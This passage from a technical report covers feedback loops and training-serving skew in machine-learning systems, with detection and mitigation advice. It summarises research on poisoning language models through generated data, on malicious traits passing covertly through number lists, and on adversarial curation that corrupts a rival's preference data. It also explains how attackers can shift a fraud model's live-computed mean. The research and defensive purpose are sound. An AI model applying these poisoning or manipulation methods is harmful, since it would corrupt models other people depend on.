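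The pattern lowers quality somewhat, because the best translation is not always the one with the most 1s. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Their French system scored 26.45. When they weighed the pattern against the system's own estimate of each candidate's quality, they could detect 85% of the marked French text, and the score fell by 0.2 points. With a cruder rule, which chose between the best two candidates by the pattern alone, they could detect almost 90%, but the score fell by about 0.4 points.

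Editing is a harder problem, because changing one word in a sentence scrambles the digits for the whole sentence. The researchers also tried hashing every run of three to five consecutive words, so that an edit affects only the runs that contain the changed word. This reduced detection in French from 85% to 77% at the same loss of quality. Hashing single words worked poorly, because a few very common words dominate any text and skew the count. With the longer runs, the test wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 7.5% of unmarked text, depending on the language.

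Even an imperfect filter of this kind would help a lot. Suppose half of the Hindi training text is the system's own output, and the filter removes 80% of that half and 5% of the human text. The model's share of the text, λ, falls from 50% to 17%. In the linear loop described at the start of the report, the factor 1/(1 − λ) falls from 2 to 1.2, so the loop would add only a fifth to an attacker's damage instead of doubling it.

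The detection step needs only the hash function, so it can also recognise translations by older versions of the system. It can't recognise a rival company's translations. It also doesn't stop an attacker who writes false translations by hand, because those carry no mark.

### What a model learns when people pick the best output

Excluding every model output from training would also discard some that people have checked and liked. People select outputs like these in their ordinary use of image services. Midjourney, for example, generates four pictures for each prompt, and the user asks for a larger version of the one they prefer. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged this way, and anyone may train a new model on it.

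Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where repeated selection leads. They assume that each picture x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. Someone who sees K pictures chooses picture x with probability

e^(r(x)) / (sum of e^(r) over the K pictures)

With four pictures whose rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, people choose the first 53% of the time, each of the middle two 20% of the time, and the last one 7% of the time.

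The next model trains on the chosen pictures. If K is large and training works perfectly, the probability of producing picture x changes to

p_new(x) = p_old(x) · e^(r(x)) / E[e^(r)]

where E is the average over the old model's outputs. Each round multiplies a picture's probability by the same kind of factor, so small preferences compound. Suppose a model makes landscapes and portraits equally often, and e^(r) is 2 for landscapes and 1 for portraits. Landscapes make up 67% of the output after one round, 80% after two and 99.9% after ten.

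Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if training uses only chosen outputs, the loop converges to the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. Each round raises the average of e^(r), where r is the reward, by an amount that depends on how much the reward varies between outputs. This variation shrinks as the loop converges. The loop can't produce anything better than the first model's best possible output, because it only changes how often each output appears.

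Retraining on selected outputs is close to reinforcement learning from human feedback, although nobody trains a reward model or tries to maximise anything. If K is the number of outputs people choose among, then for large K, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of that method with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model. The penalty therefore weakens as the loop runs. A small K slows the change: when people choose among four pictures, no picture can become more than four times as common in a single round.

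In an experiment with small photographs in ten classes, the researchers used an image classifier in place of human selectors. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else after ten rounds of retraining. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its prediction, whatever the class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than about others. Selection that isn't designed to favour one kind of picture can therefore produce much the same result as selection that is. The people who rate images for public collections are hardly a neutral group either. The documentation for one collection warns that most of its raters came from Western, educated and fairly wealthy backgrounds.

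Mixing in real photographs prevents the collapse. With two thirds real data, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose a little and then levelled off. The theory gives a guarantee when the model share λ is below 1/K. In that case, no picture ever becomes more than

(1 − λ) / (1 − λK)

times as common as it is in the real data. For four pictures and a model share of 20%, this is 0.8/0.2 = 4. At a model share of 25% the denominator is zero and the guarantee disappears, although the experiment, with a third of its data generated, shows that a loop can be stable without it.

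### When some of the choosers are malicious

Whether convergence to people's preferences is desirable depends on who the people are. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to use a rival's image service and pick the wrong pictures. Unlike the attacker in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, these users need no special prompts, because they only choose among the outputs that the service offers everyone.

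A fraction φ of the choosers is malicious and follows a different reward, r̃. The probability that picture x is chosen becomes a mixture of the two groups' choices:

(1 − φ) · e^(r(x)) / Σ e^(r) + φ · e^(r̃(x)) / Σ e^(r̃)

For large K, this formula determines how much the honest users' average reward changes in one round:

change in E[e^(r)] = (1 − φ) · Var(e^(r)) / E[e^(r)] + φ · Cov(e^(r), e^(r̃)) / E[e^(r̃)]

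The variance Var is never negative, so honest users push their own reward up. The covariance Cov is positive if malicious users tend to like the same pictures as honest users, and negative if they tend to like the pictures honest users dislike. Wei and Zhang derive upper and lower bounds with the same two terms for smaller K.

If the covariance is zero or positive, the loop still converges to what honest users prefer. Careless users who click at random have a covariance of zero, so they slow convergence without changing the result. If the covariance is negative, Wei and Zhang's guarantee no longer holds, and the reward may fall or oscillate, though not always, because the honest term can still be larger.

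In the example of landscapes and portraits, suppose malicious users have exactly the reverse preference, with e^(r̃) equal to 1 for landscapes and 2 for portraits. If landscapes are a share s of the current output, honest choices multiply that share by 2/(1 + s) and malicious ones by 1/(2 − s). Averaging these factors, with weight φ on the malicious one, and setting the result equal to 1 gives s = 2 − 3φ. The loop settles at this share when it lies between 0 and 1.

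| Malicious choosers φ | Landscapes after one round | Landscapes in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 53% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 47% | 20% |
| 70% | 43% | 0 |

The covariance is negative in every row with malicious choosers, but if they make up no more than a third of users, they only delay the outcome. They would have to outnumber the honest users to make portraits the majority. This is much more reassuring than Wei and Zhang's experiments, in which changing a fifth of the comparisons made the model's outputs go against its users' preferences.

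### How a fifth of the comparisons can reverse the result

The difference comes from an extra step in the experiments, in which a reward model selects the pictures for retraining. The reward model learns from comparisons between pairs of pictures, then selects half of the generator's output to train the next version. In the runs with an attack, it learns from the altered comparisons, so a false comparison can affect the selection of thousands of pictures that no malicious user ever saw.

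The attacking company first has to know what honest users like. Because both companies serve similar people, it can collect pictures from its rival, show them to its own customers and record which they prefer. It then decides which of these preferences its hired users should reverse. Wei and Zhang express the goal as minimising

Cov(e^(R), e^(R̃)) + α · dist(R, R̃)

Here R is a reward model trained on the true preferences, and R̃ is one trained after the reversals. The covariance term makes the two disagree as strongly as possible. The distance term, weighted by α, keeps the altered preferences close enough to normal that the rival won't notice the changes. The company can reverse only a limited fraction of the comparisons, and it repeats the calculation as the rival's model changes.

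The best set of comparisons to reverse is hard to find because testing each set means training another reward model. Wei and Zhang's main method treats comparisons as partly reversible, calculates which reversals would help most, and then fully reverses those. Methods that need less computation reverse the pairs whose rewards differ most, or those containing an especially liked or disliked picture. Another method tries many random sets and keeps those that best combine damage and concealment.

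The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, the same ten-class collection of small photographs that Ferbach and colleagues used. They numbered the classes from 0 to 9 and defined the reward as 10 minus the number, so that simulated users liked aeroplanes best and trucks least. In each round the generator made 50,000 pictures, and the reward model kept 25,000 of them.

Without an attack, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes. When the main method reversed 20% of the comparisons, the generator came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least popular classes. Reversing 20% at random had a weaker and less predictable effect. The average reward kept rising in later rounds of one run and gradually fell in another. A similar attack on a dataset with 100 classes also made the reward decline steadily.

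The results after a single round are less dramatic:

| Choice of comparisons to reverse | Average reward after one round |
|---|---|
| None | 6.36 |
| Calculated, with a different reward model from the rival's | 5.65 |
| Calculated, with the same reward model as the rival's | 5.60 |
| Largest difference in reward | 5.60 |
| Most liked or disliked picture | 5.56 |
| Best of many random sets | 5.47 |

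A generator that made every class equally often would score 5.5, so in the first round the attack does little more than cancel the users' influence. The reversal builds up over later rounds, so an operator who compared the results with past data after each update would have some time to react. Wei and Zhang write that the methods that need less computation did worse than the calculated ones, but their figures show them doing about as well or slightly better. The attack works almost as well when the attacker has to guess how the rival's reward model works.

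Checking picture quality would not reveal the attack, because the horses and ships look no worse than the aeroplanes would have. Removing unusual preferences might help, but it could also remove the honest choices of people with minority tastes. The false choices may also be hard to filter out, because the distance term is there to make them look ordinary.

These users are simulated, and they all share one simple ranking of ten classes. Real preferences depend on the prompt. Somebody who asks for a ship will not choose an aeroplane, and a paid user who did would stand out. Supplying 20% of the comparisons on a large service would also take a great many accounts. The threat is more realistic for a small service or, as with chat ratings, an obscure subject.

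### Does real data protect against this?

Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not enough. With real photographs in the mix, the generator's classes moved back towards their proportions in the real collection, but not towards the aeroplanes that users wanted. Their theory allows the average reward to fall below its level in the real data by an amount proportional to

φ / (1 − λ)

where λ is again the model share. This contains the same factor as the linear loop. It is only a limit on the damage, and the actual fall may be much smaller.

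I would not read this as a failure of real data, which does what one would expect of it. -

Including real photographs in the retraining data keeps the generator close to the real collection. This helps an operator who wants an undistorted model, but not one who wants the model to follow its users' preferences. Real photographs contain no record of those preferences, so they can't replace the honest choices that the attack has corrupted. To replace them, the operator needs comparisons from people it has reason to trust.

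### Model collapse without an attacker

Generated data can also damage a model when nobody selects the data or attacks the model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, and called the process *model collapse*.

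Rare things disappear first. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's pictures shows a lighthouse, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those pictures. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of them shows a lighthouse. In that case, the next model has no lighthouses to learn from, and neither does any model trained only on its outputs.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most such experiments throw away the old data in every round, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to everything collected so far, the error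 stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they stayed fixed throughout, which is what the comparison requires.)

A larger training set does not explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of purely generated ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple calculation shows why. Let the model consist of a single number, such as the average length of a story, which engineers estimate from a batch of stories. Each batch adds a random error with variance v. If the newest batch replaces the old one, the errors add up, and after n rounds the variance is nv. If the engineers keep everything, the newest batch is only one part in n of the training set, so it moves the estimate only 1/n as far. The variance is then

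v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65v. In the middle case, where the latest model writes a whole new set of n batches, it is v(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows very slowly but without limit.

| Training data in each round | Variance after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 10v | 100v |
| Larger and larger sets, all from the latest model | 2.9v | 5.2v |
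| Everything collected so far | 1.55v | 1.63v |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the same three patterns hold for linear models. So the two sides largely agree about what happens in each case and disagree mainly about what operators do with old data. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

A model can still get worse when old data is kept. In an experiment with an older type of image generator and photographs of faces, the error rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a loop as safe if its error stays below some limit, but that limit may be too high for an operator who cares about rare details.

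The calculation also assumes that the errors are random. Suppose an attacker shifts every generated batch by an amount a in the same direction. After 100 rounds, the total shift is 99a if each batch replaces the last. If the engineers keep everything, it is a(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2a, but it keeps growing because errors in a constant direction don't cancel. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse. Users who consistently prefer one kind of picture cause the same steady shift, even if they are honest. To keep the total shift below a fixed limit, the operator has to add fresh human data in every round, as in the linear loop.

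### Why inspecting the generated data may not be enough

An operator who can't avoid generated data might inspect it and remove anything harmful. This works if the harm is visible in individual examples, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that sometimes it isn't.

Researchers instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time, and the trained copy named it more than 60% of the time. In another experiment, the lists came from a model that earlier training had made malicious, and the researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers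 to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for models trained on lists from a normal model.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. A short calculation suggests why. Let both models start from the same parameters, and let d be the small change that gave the first one its trait. Let J describe how the outputs on the training examples respond to a change in the parameters. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the second model by an amount proportional to JᵀJd. The part of this movement that lies in the direction of d is proportional to

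d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. So imitating the first model on any subject, even numbers, moves the second one towards it or at least not away from it. The argument holds only for small changes and a shared starting point, since otherwise the same parameter change would mean something different in each model.

Feedback loops often meet that condition. When an operator updates a model by retraining the same base model on data that includes the current version's outputs, both versions share a starting point. Training the next version from a different base would probably block this route, but would cost much more. The experiments used data from a single model, so adding human-written examples might weaken the effect.

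Deliberate poisoning may not spread as easily. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary poisoning attacks mostly failed to pass from one language model to the next through generated data. A poisoned model misbehaves only on certain subjects or after a trigger phrase, and the prompts that engineers use to generate data rarely include either. If one prompt in 10,000 concerned the poisoned subject, a set of 100,000 generated examples would contain about ten bad ones.

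The researchers then designed an attack to overcome this by hiding the poisoned text inside ordinary training documents, at places where a model was likely to reproduce it when answering unrelated prompts. Much more of the poison then appeared in the generated data, and the attack worked about as well on the second model as on the first. Unlike a preference for owls, this kind of poison appears in the text, so a filter could find it if the operator knew what to look for.

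Keeping a record of which model produced each example is more reliable than judging the examples by their content. If an operator later finds that one version was poisoned, it can remove everything that version generated, including the number lists. The record is easy to keep inside the company, but once a user has copied an output to a public website, the operator needs something like the translation watermark to recognise it.

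## Features computed one way in training and another in use

A training example may not match what the live model received, even when engineers know where the example came from. Ranking and fraud models are especially prone to this mismatch because most of their inputs, called *features*, are numbers that a program must calculate, such as how many purchases a customer made in the past 30 days.

A bank that screens card payments needs these numbers both for months of stored payments and for each live one, so it usually has separate training and serving programs, as the marketplace does. Breck, Cai and colleagues observe in *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist based on Google's systems, that training code is often slow but flexible enough for experiments, while engineers heavily optimise the serving code for speed.

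Different people often write the two programs. Felipe Almeida, who describes how the digital bank Nubank handles the problem, mainly blames miscommunication between data scientists and engineers for skew at a model's first release. Later, the usual cause is a change in another team's service that supplies a feature. He gives these examples:

| Feature | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Recent purchases | Last 30 days | Last 15 days |
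| Card purchases in the last month | Settled purchases only | All purchases |
| Transfers in the last day | Past 24 hours | Since midnight |
| Size of an empty list | Missing value | 0 |

None of these mistakes causes a crash, because every value in the last column looks plausible. A thief could also exploit the midnight error, because someone who made 20 transfers late in the evening would have a count of zero just after midnight. A patient thief could discover this by trial and error.

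Lookup tables cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the bank keeps a table of fraud complaints against each shop. On 3 May, somebody uses a stolen card at a shop with no complaints. By the end of the month, the table shows one complaint, about that payment. A model trained using the table at that point will learn that fraudulent payments go to shops with complaints, but when the next stolen card is used, nobody will have complained about that payment yet. Baylor, Breck and colleagues (2017) warn in *TFX*, a paper on Google's machine-learning platform, that a model trained on data that accidentally includes the answer will pass validation and then do badly in use.

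Tables can also go out of date. Zinkevich mentions one at the Google Play app store that nobody had refreshed for six months. Refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%.

### A payment of 70 and two different means

In an invented fraud model with a single feature, the training program scales each payment x by subtracting the mean payment and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely payments vary. The model then calculates

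score = σ( 1.5 × (x − mean) / deviation − 2 )

where σ is the same function as in the chat-model formulas. In training, the mean is 50 and the deviation is 10. A payment of 70 therefore becomes 2.0, the expression inside σ is 1, and the score is 0.73. If the serving program uses a mean of 60, the same payment becomes 1.0, the expression is −0.5, and the score falls to 0.38.

| Payment | Score with mean 50 | Score with mean 60 |
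|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 70 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

If the bank blocks everything that scores above 0.5, the fault raises the limit from about 63 to about 73, so every payment in between now goes through. But larger payments still get higher scores than smaller ones. A common measure of quality, the *AUC*, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example (here, a fraudulent payment) above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change.

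A wrong mean also leaves the order unchanged in any other model that adds up weighted features and applies σ to the total, since it changes every total by the same amount. A shop that uses such a model only to sort search results might never be affected. A wrong standard deviation can change the order, because it changes how much the feature counts relative to the others.

### When live traffic sets the mean

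The serving program might arrive at 60 because it recalculates the mean from recent payments, perhaps to keep up with inflation. In that case, anyone who sends enough payments can shift everyone's scores. If a fraction q of the payments come from an attacker, and each is for an amount v, the mean becomes

50 + q(v − 50)

To raise the mean to 60, the attacker needs 20% of the traffic with payments of 100, but only 1% with payments of 1,050. The payments don't have to succeed if the program includes blocked attempts in the mean.

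The attack is stronger if the program also recalculates the deviation. With 1% of payments at 1,050, the deviation rises from 10 to about 100. A payment of 70 then becomes 0.1 and scores 0.14, close to the 0.10 for a payment of 50. The large decoys score almost 1, and the bank blocks them. The attacker loses those accounts, but thefts of 70 elsewhere go through. As in the attacks on test-time adaptation, the attacker changes the predictions for other people's inputs without waiting for the next retraining.

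An operator can limit the damage by capping each payment at 100 before calculating the mean, which cuts the effect of the 1% attack from 10 points to half a point. A few extreme values also have little effect on the median. If honest payments follow a bell curve, the 1% attack raises the median only from 50 to about 50.1.

It is simpler to fix the mean and deviation at training time and release them with the model. They will go out of date, but so will the model's weights, and retraining can update both together. The exact mean matters less than using the same one in training and in use. If the training program had also used a mean of 60, the model could have learned an offset of −0.5 instead of −2, and a payment of 70 would again score 0.73.

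### Saving the features that the model received

Google's most direct remedy is Rule 29 in Zinkevich's guide, which recommends logging the features at serving time and training on that log. The training program then doesn't need to recalculate them. This also solves the problem with the complaints table, because the log preserves the count of zero that the model received on 3 May. If logging every example is impractical, logging a small sample still lets engineers check whether the features match between training and serving.

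Zinkevich reports that the YouTube home page team switched to this method "with significant quality improvements" and simpler code, but he gives no figure. The simpler code may have contributed to the improvements by making later mistakes less likely.

Logging makes training match serving even if the serving program is wrong. If the live program counts 15 days of purchases instead of 30, a model trained on the log will learn from 15-day counts and may work well, so the problem is mostly that the feature's name is misleading. A feature that is always missing in use will also be missing from the log, so the model will learn to predict without it.

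But logs record manipulated inputs as accurately as genuine ones. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes would have worked just as well with perfect logs, because the messages the filter received did contain the attacker's words. Logging also doesn't provide labels for blocked payments, so the bank still needs held-out traffic.

The attack on the mean would also make the log inconsistent, because a payment of 70 would appear as 2.0 before the attack and 1.0 during it. A model trained on both periods would receive two different values for the same amount. The bank can avoid this by also logging the original amount, the mean, the deviation and the code version. Engineers can then rescale all the payments in the same way, after removing the decoys if they can identify them.

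Old logs don't contain new features, so engineers can either wait for new logs to accumulate or fill in past values from other stored data. Breck and colleagues point out that filling in past values probably needs entirely separate code. The features could then be computed differently in training and in use, which logging was meant to prevent.

### Snapshots, shared code and one deliberate difference

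For tables that change slowly, Zinkevich's Rule 31 suggests saving a copy every hour or day and training on the copy closest in time to each request. He notes that this doesn't fully solve the problem. It works poorly for the features that matter most in fraud detection, because a thief can use a stolen card twelve times in ten minutes, and a copy from the previous midnight would show none of those payments.

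Zinkevich's Rule 32 is to share code between training and serving wherever possible. The two programs have to fetch their data differently, but he suggests that both put it in the same human-readable format and use the same code to convert it into the model's inputs. That is hard to do if the programs are in different languages, so he advises writing both in the same language.

Google's TFX platform goes further and exports the transformations as part of the trained model. This is particularly important for features such as the type of shop, which the model receives as an ID number. Suppose the training program numbers the types by how common they are, with groceries as 1 and travel as 2. If travel overtakes groceries the next month and the serving program renumbers the types, the old model will treat every grocery payment as travel. Baylor and colleagues note that this kind of inconsistency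 can't arise if the numbering is part of the model.

Shared code can't correct data that was already different when it arrived. It can also make mistakes harder to notice, because an error in the code produces the same wrong value in training and in use. Breck and his co-authors warn that errors in features may be almost impossible to detect once they are in both the training data and the test data.

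In one case, Zinkevich recommends a deliberate difference between training and serving, to counter a feedback loop. People click the first app in a list partly because it is first. A ranking model trained on those clicks will overrate the app and keep it at the top. To prevent this, engineers can include each app's position as a feature in training, so that the model attributes some of the clicks to position. When the model is in use, they give every app the same default position, because the model has to score the apps before their order is known. Zinkevich advises keeping the position feature separate from the rest of the model, ideally by adding its effect to the score at the end. An automatic test for skew would have to exclude this feature.

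### Running the same record through both programs

Zinkevich's Rule 37 is to measure the skew, separating three drops in performance that a single overall figure would combine. In an invented example, a fraud model is right about 95% of its training examples, 93% of examples held back from the same period, 91% of the next day's stored examples and 84% of live payments. The first two drops are normal, though a large drop on the next day's data can mean that some features go out of date quickly. The third drop probably indicates an engineering error, because the model should give exactly the same result for the same example, whether that example is stored or live.

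The accounts by Zinkevich, Breck and colleagues and Almeida together suggest a test that can locate such an error:

1. Give each live request an identifier, and log the original request, its features, the model version and the score.
2. Run the training program on the same request, using only information that was available at the time.
3. Match the two sets of results by identifier, and keep any that appear on only one side.
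4. Compare the features one by one.
5. Run the logged features through the training copy of the model and compare the scores.

If the features differ in step 4, the fault is in the feature code or its data. If the features match but the scores in step 5 don't, the two copies of the model, or the software that runs them, must differ.

Keeping the unmatched records reveals requests that the model was never meant to handle. In Almeida's example, a model is trained on customers' first loans, but engineers mistakenly use it for later loans too. Those later loans have no match in the training data, so a comparison limited to matching records would leave them out.

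Most values should be identical, but Python and Java may calculate slightly different decimals, so Almeida allows a small tolerance for those. For each feature, he plots the daily percentage of exact matches and the size of the differences, because the percentage alone can be misleading. In one of his sample charts, about 90% of a feature's values match on one day and about 60% on another, but the average error is larger on the first day because a few values are extremely wrong. For fraud detection, errors at the extremes may be more serious. If the match rate drops suddenly and stays low, another team has usually changed something.

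A bank can run the test before a new model affects anyone by using it in *shadow mode*, in which the model receives live requests but the bank ignores its predictions. The bank can also use a golden set, as for spam filters. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* recommends one after describing a serving system that reads a postal code as a cost. Because people choose the expected answers, the set can also catch an error that the training and serving programs share. It has to contain original requests, because testing with already calculated features skips the code most likely to be wrong.

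Few Google teams were running such tests when Breck and colleagues interviewed the people behind 36 systems. The researchers called the skew test perhaps the most important on their list and the least implemented, partly because it is difficult to build. One team discovered that a thousand lines of untested code were creating its features. Baylor and colleagues similarly found that no product team asked for the automatic model checks in TFX, and few turned them on until they had a real failure that the checks would have prevented.

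### Why distribution monitors can miss skew

Many operators instead monitor the *distribution* of each feature, meaning how often each value occurs. They might compare its average and its share of missing values with the previous week's. This detects changes over time, but it misses errors that were there from the start, such as a serving program that has always counted 15 days instead of 30.

Comparing live data with training data is more effective. Google Play compared its serving logs with its training data from the same day and found a few features that were always present in training and always missing from the logs. In an A/B test, removing this skew raised the install rate on the store's main landing page by 2%, according to Baylor and colleagues. (The stale table that Zinkevich mentions produced the same percentage, but the two accounts describe different faults.)

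Even this comparison can miss errors that leave the totals unchanged. Suppose a faulty program gives each customer the next customer's purchase count:

| Customer | Correct count, used in training | Count in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 5 |

Each value occurs equally often in both columns, so the columns have the same average, minimum and maximum. A monitor that compares distributions would not detect a problem, but a record-by-record test would find no matches.

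The attack on the mean can also go unnoticed if the bank monitors only the scaled payments. These always have an average of 0 and a deviation of 1, however many decoys the attacker sends, because the bank subtracts the current mean and divides by the current deviation. The bank would have to monitor the original amounts, where an average of 60 instead of 50 would be easy to see. A record-by-record test might not help, because all the values would match if the training program used the same recalculated mean.

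Monitoring distributions is therefore still worthwhile, particularly for detecting manipulation, but operators have to set the alarms carefully. Baylor and colleagues found that engineers turn off data checks that raise too many false alarms. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues reported a method that averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier one in a case study at a large technology company. Greater precision means that a larger share of the alarms are justified, but the method doesn't necessarily catch more of the faults.

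### Better in testing, no better in use

Pinterest's advertising engineers published an account of such a failure in February 2026. sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a summary of their post, describes a model that predicts whether an advertisement will lead to a sale or similar result. New versions of the model kept doing better in offline tests without improving results for live users. daily.dev's *Bridging the Gap*, another summary, reports that one measure of error fell by 20% to 45% offline, while the A/B tests were neutral or negative. The engineers first ruled out faulty offline tests, differences in which advertisements users saw, and server failures.

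One cause was missing features. The model works at an early stage of ranking and uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent each item. The next stage gets its features from a feature store, a central system that calculates features for several models, but Pinterest prepares the embeddings in advance through a separate path. Several important groups of features were in the training logs but had never been added to that path, so the model learned to rely on information it would not have in use. According to sysdesign-wiki, the engineers found the gap by comparing the features used offline with a dashboard of those available online, and then added the missing ones.

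Almeida recommends feature stores to avoid skew, and they probably do help, but only for models that get their features from the store. Logs have a similar limit. To follow Rule 29, Pinterest would have needed to log what this model received, since a signal can be available elsewhere in the system and never reach the model.

The other cause was a mismatch between model versions. One half of the model produces an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for the user's request, and the other half produces one for each item. Such a model typically scores an item by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose the old version represents both a request and a suitable item as (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. After retraining, the new version might represent both as (0, 1), which also gives 1. But if the new request embedding is compared with the item embedding left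 over from the old version, the score is 0, even though each half works correctly and the item hasn't changed.

An operator who often retrains the model faces this risk at every update, because recalculating the embeddings of a large collection takes time. Scores produced during the changeover also affect what users see and click, and those clicks can make suitable items look unpopular in the next retraining set.

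DoorDash had a similar gap between offline and online results in its advertising models. It reports reducing the difference in AUC from 4.3% to 0.76%, and emphasises keeping features consistent and up to date. A gap in AUC means the order of the scores was different, so a wrong mean in a simple additive model could not have caused it.

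## Images decoded and resized differently after training

An image model's input is the result of a calculation, like the purchase counts and table lookups in fraud and advertising models, so it can also differ between training and use. The knife photograph that a seller uploads to the marketplace is a JPEG file, which a program has to decompress into a grid of numbers. Engineers usually leave this to a software library such as Pillow or OpenCV, or to a decoder built into a chip. These tools often return slightly different numbers for the same file.

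### One JPEG file on its way to the model

A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine stripes. The decoder unpacks the strength F(k, l) of each pattern and calculates the value at row m and column n of the block:

f(m, n) = Σ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos[(2m + 1)πk/16] cos[(2n + 1)πl/16]

The sum runs over k and l from 0 to 7, and α is √(1/8) for index 0 and 1/2 otherwise.

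Suppose the block is a single flat tone, so that only F(0, 0) is nonzero, and its value is 100. Every pixel then gets 100/8 = 12.5. JPEG measures brightness relative to 128, so the pixel value is 140.5, which must be rounded to a whole number. A decoder that calculates exactly and rounds halves up returns 141. One that rounds intermediate results may get 140.499 and return 140. Both are correct, since they follow the same formula. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) add in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* that some libraries use a faster version of the calculation that gives up some image quality.

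The decoder then has to produce red, green and blue values, because JPEG stores brightness separately from colour. NV12, a format that many hardware decoders use, does the same. Each NV12 pixel has its own brightness value but shares its colour values with three neighbours, so a program has to fill in the missing colours and round again. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment systems, gives two versions of the conversion. For a grey pixel with brightness code 86, the decimal version gives 1.164383 × (86 − 16) = 81.5, which rounds to 82. The whole-number version gives (298 × 70 + 128)/256 = 81.98 and drops the fraction, leaving 81.

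Libraries also disagree about the order of the colours. OpenCV returns blue first for historical reasons, while most newer tools return red first.

An engineer using the classifier Inception-v3 should crop each picture to its central 87.5% and resize it to 299 by 299 pixels, according to *MLModelScope* (Dakkak, Li and colleagues, 2020), which describes a platform for testing models. If the engineer forgets the crop, objects in the picture reach the model an eighth smaller in width and height than they should.

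After resizing, the program scales each pixel value p, which runs from 0 to 255. MobileNet, a family of small models for phones, takes p/127.5 − 1, which is between −1 and 1. DenseNet, another classifier, takes p/255, which is between 0 and 1. If a developer prepares MobileNet's input with DenseNet's formula, black becomes 0, MobileNet's value for mid-grey, instead of −1. The whole picture is washed out, but the program doesn't crash.

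### Shrinking eight pixels to two

Resizing leaves the most room for choice. Take a row of eight pixels that crosses a thin, bright blade on a dark background:

20, 20, 200, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20

To shrink the row to two pixels, the program replaces each group of four with a single value. The nearest-pixel method copies one of the four, but the centre of each group falls between two pixels, and libraries round that position differently, so they may copy different pixels. The *bilinear* method in its simplest form takes a weighted average of the two pixels on either side of the centre, and *area averaging* averages all four.

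| Method | First new pixel | Second new pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel, copying the first of each four | 20 | 20 |
| Nearest pixel, copying the third of each four | 200 | 20 |
| Simple bilinear, averaging the middle two | 110 | 20 |
| Area averaging, using all four | 65 | 20 |

The blade vanishes, stays fully bright or fades, depending on the method. Wang and her or his colleagues' own demonstration is more extreme.

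When Wang and colleagues shrank a synthetic test image from 6 by 6 pixels to 3 by 3 with the nearest-pixel method, Pillow returned a completely black picture and OpenCV a completely white one.

Resizing methods with the same name can give different results in different libraries. Pillow's bilinear method averages over a wider area when it shrinks a picture a lot, while OpenCV's uses only the closest pixels. An engineer who documents the method only as "bilinear" therefore leaves out information that a colleague using a different library needs.

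Shrinking also affects the labels in a retraining set. As *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) points out, people judge the full-resolution picture, but the model receives only the processed one. If the blade has vanished, a careful reviewer's "weapon" label enters the retraining set beside pixels that show no weapon. (Attackers can also exploit resizing deliberately, as the next section explains.)

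### Small losses and large ones

Three groups of researchers measured how much such differences harm classifiers' performance. *SysNoise* tested classifiers trained with DALI, a library from the chip company NVIDIA, on images processed with three other decoders, up to 11 resizing methods and a conversion to the NV12 colour format and back. Dakkak and colleagues changed one pre-processing step at a time for six well-known classifiers. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) introduced typical programming mistakes into apps on Pixel phones. All three used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

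| Difference from training | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|
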